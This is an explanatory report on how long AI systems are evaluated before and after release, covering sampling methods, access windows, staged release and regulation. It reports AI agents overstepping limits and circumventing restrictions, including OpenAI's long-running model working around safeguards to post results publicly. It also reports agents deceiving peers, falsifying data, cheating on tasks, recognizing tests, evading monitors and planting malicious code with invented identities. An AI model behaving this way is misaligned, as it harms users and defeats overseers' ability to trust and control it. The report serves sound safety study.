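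When a query rarely elicits a harmful answer, measuring how often it does can take thousands of answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number needed by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and correcting for the difference. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version once in 10. Evaluators who take 500 answers from the unsafe version would get about 50 harmful ones. If the original model is 1,000 times less likely to give each of these, each counts as a thousandth of a case. The total is then 0.05 cases in 500 answers, which is the correct rate of 1 in 10,000. If the evaluators took 500 answers from the original model instead, they would have a 95% chance of finding no harmful ones.

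In experiments, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling. The experiments also showed that small samples can rank models in the wrong order. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B initially gave harmful answers to fewer of the 313 harmful questions than Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B did, but the order had reversed after 1,000 answers per question. After 10,000, Llama had answered 74% of the questions harmfully at least once, and Qwen 64%. These later results matter because someone who needs only one harmful answer can keep asking. Both models are small, however.

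### OpenAI's long-running model

Some failures appear only if the system runs for long enough. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. Once a limited group of employees began using it, the model took several unwanted actions that OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed.

In one case, a user told the model to report its results only on an internal channel, but the benchmark's instructions called for posting them on a public website. The model spent about an hour getting past restrictions meant to keep it from posting publicly, then posted the results there. Earlier models had given up. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem and worked around a safeguard that had blocked its first attempt.

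In a half-hour test of the first task, the model would have stayed within its limits. Even a longer test might not have caught the failure, because OpenAI's controls mostly judged one action at a time, and a series of acceptable-looking steps can lead to something the user would never have approved. Evaluators would have needed to run the model for longer and assess where its actions were heading. OpenAI does not report how many sessions went wrong, so it's unclear how rare these failures were.

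OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It found that its models retained instructions less well during long sessions, and trained the new model to retain them. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user has checked it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low severity.

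OpenAI then restored limited access and reported in July that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. That is encouraging, but a test built from past incidents works best for finding the same failures, and several weeks of use by a small group may be too little to reveal others.

### Fifteen days in a simulated town

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents in runs of 15 days, much longer than most tests last. Each simulated town had ten agents, shared rules, limited resources and a town hall where the agents could vote on new laws. Agents that ran out of energy died. Four of the towns each used a different model, and a fifth mixed all four.

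| Model | Agents alive after 15 days | Share of actions that were theft, violence or arson | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0% | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 5.3% | 5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0.4% | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 4.6% | 4 |
| Mixed | 3 | 0.04% to 4.2%, depending on the model | 12 |

The ranking depends on which outcome you measure. The Claude agents committed no crimes but had the most confirmed deceptions, mainly telling others they had run out of credits when they had some left. They also had more time to deceive, since all the Grok agents died within four days. Deception rates per agent per day were similar, at 0.12 for Claude and at least 0.10 for Grok. GPT-5-mini looks almost harmless if you count only crimes, but its agents never organized themselves and all died.

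The towns had clearly diverged within the first week, and Akkil and colleagues say their outcomes were essentially fixed by then. In this setting, a one-week test would probably have led to the same conclusions as a 15-day one. Testing each model separately would have revealed less about the mixed town, where the Grok agents' crime rate was only 0.4%, about a tenth of the rate in the Grok-only town.

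The researchers ran each town several times and say the overall pattern was consistent, but the published figures come from one run per town. They used cheaper models rather than the companies' best ones and make no claim about which company's models are safer.

### Do aggressive models lose rank on longer tasks?

The data in *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) don't support an explanation given in *The Long-Horizon Evaluation Gap*, an online article that takes its figures from that paper. The article states that model rankings reverse on long tasks because "aggressively decisive" models do well on short tasks but commit too early to a bad strategy on long ones, which would mean that short tests favor aggressive models.

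Khanal and colleagues gave ten open-weight models 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing. The short tasks would take a person up to five minutes, and the longest at least two hours. They also looked for "meltdowns", in which a model's use of tools suddenly becomes disorganized. They attribute meltdowns to more aggressive strategies with many steps, which sometimes spiral out of control.

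| Model | Success on short tasks | Success on the longest tasks | Meltdowns on the longest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 66.7% | 0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 82.8% | 13% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9% | 79.8% | 4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 79.8% | 19% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 34.3% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 54.5% | 0% |

GLM-4.5 Air fell from first place to fourth with no detected meltdowns on the longest tasks. The two models with the most meltdowns, DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5, stayed near the top. By this measure, the models that lost rank were the less reliable rather than the more aggressive ones.

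GLM's fall is also less dramatic than it sounds, because the top four models' scores on short tasks were within the margin of error of one another. Another set of results in the same paper puts GLM last of the four, at 91%. Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B provide stronger evidence that short tests can mislead, since they were almost level on short tasks and 20 points apart on the longest.

Longer tasks don't change rankings by themselves. If one model completes each step correctly 99% of the time and another 98%, they will finish 90% and 82% of 10-step tasks, and 37% and 13% of 100-step tasks. The relative gap grows, but the better model stays ahead. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports roughly this kind of decline in completion rates across 10,664 runs. Two models can swap places only if the chance of failing at each step changes with the length of the task, or if longer tasks require different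 skills.

The skills that longer tasks require may explain GLM's failures on them better than their length does. On the longest tasks, 25% of its runs ended before it completed the first part, compared with 1% on short tasks. Across the two longer groups of tasks, it completed 91% of the document tasks and 77% of the programming tasks, but only half of the web research. Someone choosing a model for web research would therefore learn more from testing it on realistic research tasks than from making an unrelated test longer.

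The study doesn't show whether short tests favor systems that accept larger delayed or rare losses, because Khanal and colleagues measured how much of each task a model completed, not the damage it did along the way. A model that finishes 80% of its tasks but deletes someone's files during another would still rank near the top.

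## How long to evaluate an AI system before and after release

Evaluators can accumulate many hours of testing in a few days by running many copies of a model at once, but they can't speed up a harm that takes months to appear. AI companies rarely give outside evaluators more than a few weeks before a release.

### How long outside evaluators get

miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, lists the access times that companies and evaluators have published. An AI model did most of the research, and miclchen spot-checked it. The table takes its first six rows from that list. The last two come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, and from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio are independent organizations that test AI models,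 and AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.

| Model | Released | Evaluator | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
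| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo | 3 days |

These figures may not be typical, because many companies don't say how long their evaluators had. Some evaluators get no time. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release.

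Companies also learn about a model from their employees' use of it. OpenAI limited internal use of GPT-6 Astra before making it more widely available to staff. Anthropic describes its evidence about Mythos 5.1's alignment as somewhat weaker than its earlier evidence about Mythos 5, because employees had used the new model less.

New models soon replace the ones that evaluators tested. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 about 10 weeks after Opus 4.5, and Fable 5.1 12 weeks after Fable 5. OpenAI took 18 weeks to get from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, according to the date on OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). If a company replaces its model every 12 weeks, a harm that takes six months to appear will surface after users have moved on by two models, and it could be difficult to trace to the right one.

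### What more time would buy

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious vulnerabilities. They can run existing tests, but they usually lack time to design new ones or repeat those that failed. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected that developing the necessary experiments would take too long.

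A short window can also end before evaluators have checked a fix. AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards for a whole class of harmful requests, for GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed this. But AISI could not verify the final version's safeguards, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). A few more days of access to that version might have let AISI determine whether the fix worked.

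More time would help less with some other problems. In its three days with GPT-6 Astra, Apollo ran one simulated research task 10,000 times. Astra falsified data in 17 runs, compared with 36 of 100 runs for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Ten thousand runs are enough to measure a rate of 0.17%. However, Astra's written reasoning showed that it suspected a test in 41% to 51% of Apollo's samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Given this and the short window, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. A month of similar tests would not remove the doubt created by Astra's suspicion that it was being tested.

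METR (2026) had a different problem when it tried to estimate the *time horizon* of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting those attempts as failures gave a time horizon of about 11 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considers neither figure a robust measurement. Even if evaluators ran the same tasks for longer, they would still have to decide how to count the cheating.

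Longer access also has drawbacks. Charnock and colleagues point out that companies need staff to supervise it and may have to delay a release. The model may also change in the meantime, so that evaluators test a different version from the one the company releases.

### Choosing an evaluation horizon

A company can work out how long to evaluate a system by listing the harms it might cause, then estimating each one's rate, latency and severity and whether anyone could undo it. If evaluators need n uses to measure a harm, the trial provides v uses a month, and the harm takes L months to appear, then

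time needed ≈ n / v + L

Suppose a company has built an AI agent that pays invoices for small businesses and would make 50,000 payments a month in a pilot. The company decides the highest rate of each harm it could accept, then uses the rule of three to find how many payments without that harm would support the claim that the true rate is no higher. All the figures are invented.

| Harm | Loss per case | Acceptable rate | Payments needed | Latency | Time needed |
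|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment the customer didn't authorize | $500, usually recoverable | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 2 days | 20 days |
| Invoice paid twice | $1,000, usually recoverable | 1 in 2,000 | 6,000 | 1 month | 5 weeks |
| Fake invoice paid to a fraudster | $20,000, rarely recoverable | 1 in 50,000 | 150,000 | 3 months | 6 months |
| Attack that redirects many customers' payments at once | Millions, rarely recoverable | Close to zero | More than any pilot could supply | Hours | Not feasible |

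A one-month pilot would be long enough to test for unauthorized payments but would reveal nothing about fake invoices, which are discovered only when the real supplier asks for its money. Doubling the pilot to 100,000 payments a month would cut the time needed to test for fake invoices from six months to four and a half, but no pilot of any size could do it in less than three months.

Human clerks also pay fake invoices, so the company has to compare the AI system's error rate with theirs, just as heart attack rates had to be compared between people who took rofecoxib and people who didn't. It should leave a random group of customers with clerks and plan to observe more payments than the rule of three suggests.

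The large attack needs another approach because one attacker could exploit the same weakness in every copy of the agent. The payments are therefore not independent, and a clean record is weak evidence about whether an attack that nobody has tried yet would succeed. Red-teaming may find the weakness, and a daily limit on payments to new accounts would reduce the loss even if testers miss it.

Published tests can help the company choose a model, but they don't show how often it will make unauthorized payments in real use. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorized transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests, and GPT-6 Astra in 6.8%. Giving the models a policy on when to ask for approval lowered these figures to 7.4% and 4.3%. OpenAI designed the tests to provoke mistakes, so real rates should be much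 lower. But the results suggest that requiring approval could prevent many bad payments, whichever model the company picks.

OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with Astra. A monitor flagged 34 for serious misbehavior, such as deleting stored data without asking. It flagged none at its highest level, which covers harmful actions that form part of a broader plan. By the rule of three, the rate of flags at that level could still be as high as 1 in 18,000. If the same bound applied to payments, an agent that handled a million a month could take about 55 such actions in that time. Like OpenAI's earlier simulations, the replays covered only one turn each, so they provide little evidence about slow harms.

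### The cost of waiting

Suppose the agent saves $2 per payment and would handle a million payments a month if every customer used it. It may have a hidden weakness that makes it pay a fake invoice once in 1,000 payments. If each fake invoice is for $20,000, the losses average $20 per payment, so the agent would lose $18 per payment after counting the savings.

The company can release the agent to everyone now, or run the 50,000-payment pilot for four months first. If the weakness exists, a full release would reveal it after three months, when the first losses appear. The pilot would reveal it by the end of the fourth month, when about 50 losses from the first month's payments have appeared. In either case, the company then stops using the agent. The table shows the result over six months.

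| Choice | No weakness | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone now | Gain of $12 million | Loss of $54 million |
| Four-month pilot, then release | Gain of $4.4 million | Loss of $3.6 million |

The pilot costs $7.6 million in lost savings if the agent is sound and avoids $50.4 million in losses if it isn't, so it is worth running if the chance of a weakness is above 7.6/58, or about 13%. On these figures, a company that is 95% sure its agent is sound should release it at once, though many companies would pay something to avoid a small chance of losing $54 million.

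The threshold depends on whose losses the company counts. If it earns a fee on each payment and its customers bear the losses from fraud, waiting costs the company money while most of the benefit goes to them.

The four-month pilot also wouldn't show that the loss rate is no higher than the acceptable 1 in 50,000. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000, the first month's payments would produce only two or three losses, which the company might attribute to bad luck. The company would have to keep monitoring the agent after releasing it to everyone.

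### When use grows faster than harm appears

The calculation assumed that use stays constant after release, but use of a successful AI product can grow quickly. If use doubles every d months and a harm takes L months to appear, then by the time the first users' harms appear, use has grown by a factor of

2^(L/d)

If the number of users doubles every two months and harms take six months to appear, the number of users grows by a factor of 2³, or 8, in that time. A service that starts with 10,000 users would have 80,000 when the first harms appear. If investigators then need two months to confirm the cause, it would have 160,000.

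Growth also makes a harm look rarer than it is. After a year, every harm that has appeared comes from the first six months of use. With use doubling every two months, those six months account for only a ninth of all use so far:

(2³ − 1) / (2⁶ − 1) = 7/63 = 1/9

A company that divides the harms it has seen by total use would therefore report a ninth of the true rate. It should divide by only the use that is at least six months old, because more recent use hasn't had time to cause visible harm.

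Holding use at its starting level for the first six months would prevent about 70% of the harms that are on their way when the first one appears, because with growth, total use over that period would be about 3.4 times as high.

### What each option can reveal

| Option | Harms it can reveal | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Longer trial | Late harms that appear before it ends | Rare harms, unless it is also large |
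| Larger trial | Rare harms that appear quickly | Late harms |
| Staged release | Harms that appear before the next stage | Harms that take longer than a stage |
| Long-term holdout | Late changes in common outcomes | Very rare harms, and harms that affect both groups |
| Monitoring after release | Rare harms, and late ones if records link them to the system | Harms that nobody looks for |
| Withdrawal | None, but it prevents further harm | Harm already done |

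A staged release can be too quick to provide much evidence. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organizations first and planned to add paying ChatGPT users within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026). Stages that short could reveal obvious flattery or a software crash, but not the fake invoices in the payments example, which would require each stage to last more than three months.

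Long-term holdouts are harder to run for AI models than for website features because the company has to keep an old model running, and that model may be more dangerous. In tests by the security company Gray Swan, attackers hid malicious instructions in material that the model read. When they had up to 15 attempts per scenario, they succeeded an estimated 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% against Astra. A company that kept some users on Sol for a year as a comparison group would leave them less protected against these attacks. For the payments agent, customers who still use human clerks would make a better holdout.

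Companies can quickly withdraw a model that they run on their own servers. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 and suspended it on June 12 (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of its cybersecurity safeguards, and the US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. It restored access on July 1 with a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests than before.

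The suspension may have prevented little harm, because Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws. The episode shows that a company can withdraw a major model within days, but also that users may lose it for nearly three weeks over a problem that turns out to be minor.

### When nobody can undo the harm

A company that relies on staged release, monitoring and withdrawal accepts some harm in order to learn from it. These methods are poor protection against a harm so severe that even one case is unacceptable. For such harms, evaluators have to look for the dangerous ability itself before release, and the company has to limit what the system can do in case they miss it.

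Testing a dangerous model for longer can also cause harm. AISI tested the cyber abilities of AI models with internet access and with the developers' cyber safeguards switched off, and agents took unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs. Ticong reports that one agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real harm. Longer tests would need better containment to avoid causing an accident.

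Publishing a model's *weights*, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run it, removes most of the developer's options for responding after release. People can copy the weights, run them on their own computers and remove the safeguards. The developer can't recall the copies, monitor their use or limit how fast that use grows. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, add that attackers would then be on essentially the same footing as evaluators, with unlimited time to find what the evaluators missed. A developer could first offer the model only through its own servers, for longer than the harms it is worried about would take to appear, and publish the weights afterward. That would at least provide evidence from use while the developer can still withdraw the model.

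### What the rules require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to setting a minimum, with at least 20 business days described as appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. METR had half that time with Mythos 5.1, although Anthropic lists the Code among the rules its compliance framework covers. This doesn't prove a breach, since the 20-day figure doesn't apply to every evaluation and METR was not the only evaluator.

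Those 20 days are also working time for evaluators, and the Code doesn't require anyone to follow users for a month, let alone for the year that the ICH E1 guideline recommends for 100 patients on a long-term drug. An evaluator could satisfy the Code with no evidence about emotional dependence or lost skills.

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to collect and analyze data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime (Article 72). Article 60 lets providers test some of these systems in real conditions before release for up to six months, with one possible extension of another six. The article limits the length of these tests because they expose people to an unapproved system, but it sets no minimum.

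The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most efforts to manage AI risks were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into legal requirements. Anthropic has promised the US government expanded early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, but the promise does not specify a number of days.

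A company that grants access voluntarily can also attach conditions. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under an agreement that gave OpenAI the right to block conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information. METR did not change its conclusions after OpenAI's review, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Transformer argues that no AI company should make the final decision on whether its own model is safe to release.

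### Release early or test longer?

*Iterative deployment* means releasing systems step by step and using the results to improve the safeguards and the next system. Its supporters argue that some failures appear only in real use. Employees' use of OpenAI's long-running model is good evidence for this, because it revealed unwanted actions that the company's tests had missed.

The argument is stronger because models are getting better at recognizing tests. When OpenAI replayed its employees' coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation in 9.6% of them, compared with 0.76% for the models that had done the original work. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous abilities could go undetected before release because models can recognize tests.

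Users may also discover abilities that evaluators missed. Barnett and Thiergart describe a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of one type of software flaw. Other researchers later gave the same model better tools and instructions, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts. GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, but tests still show what a model can do with current methods, and people will keep inventing new ones after the test ends.

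Supporters of longer testing can point to GPT-5.5's jailbreak, which AISI found before the public could use it. Finding it took only six hours, so waiting for real attackers to discover it would have been hard to justify. People harmed after a release also usually haven't agreed to take part in an experiment.

Developers can learn from a system's use only if someone monitors it after release. Williams and Scurrell (2026) argue in *The Watchtower Imperative* that fixed tests before release can't detect dependence or skill loss that builds up over months. This seems to favor iterative deployment, but they also cite a finding that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA have a plan for surveillance after deployment. Releasing a system without such a plan exposes people to the risk while providing little of the evidence that was supposed to justify the release.

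Monitoring may also become less reliable. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal misbehavior in its written reasoning and can sometimes evade monitors when instructed to. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behavior. If a later model showed far fewer problems, METR would worry that it had learned to hide them. METR says a traditional evaluation before release can't settle whether a model is hiding problems, because evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems. Giving them more time with the finished model would therefore not be enough.

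The choice between the two approaches depends mainly on how much harm would occur before anyone noticed and whether it could be undone. Iterative deployment suits a payments agent with low transfer limits, provided that each stage lasts longer than it takes to discover fraud. It is a poor choice for a model that might help someone build a biological weapon, because one successful attack could kill many people before anyone traced it to the model.
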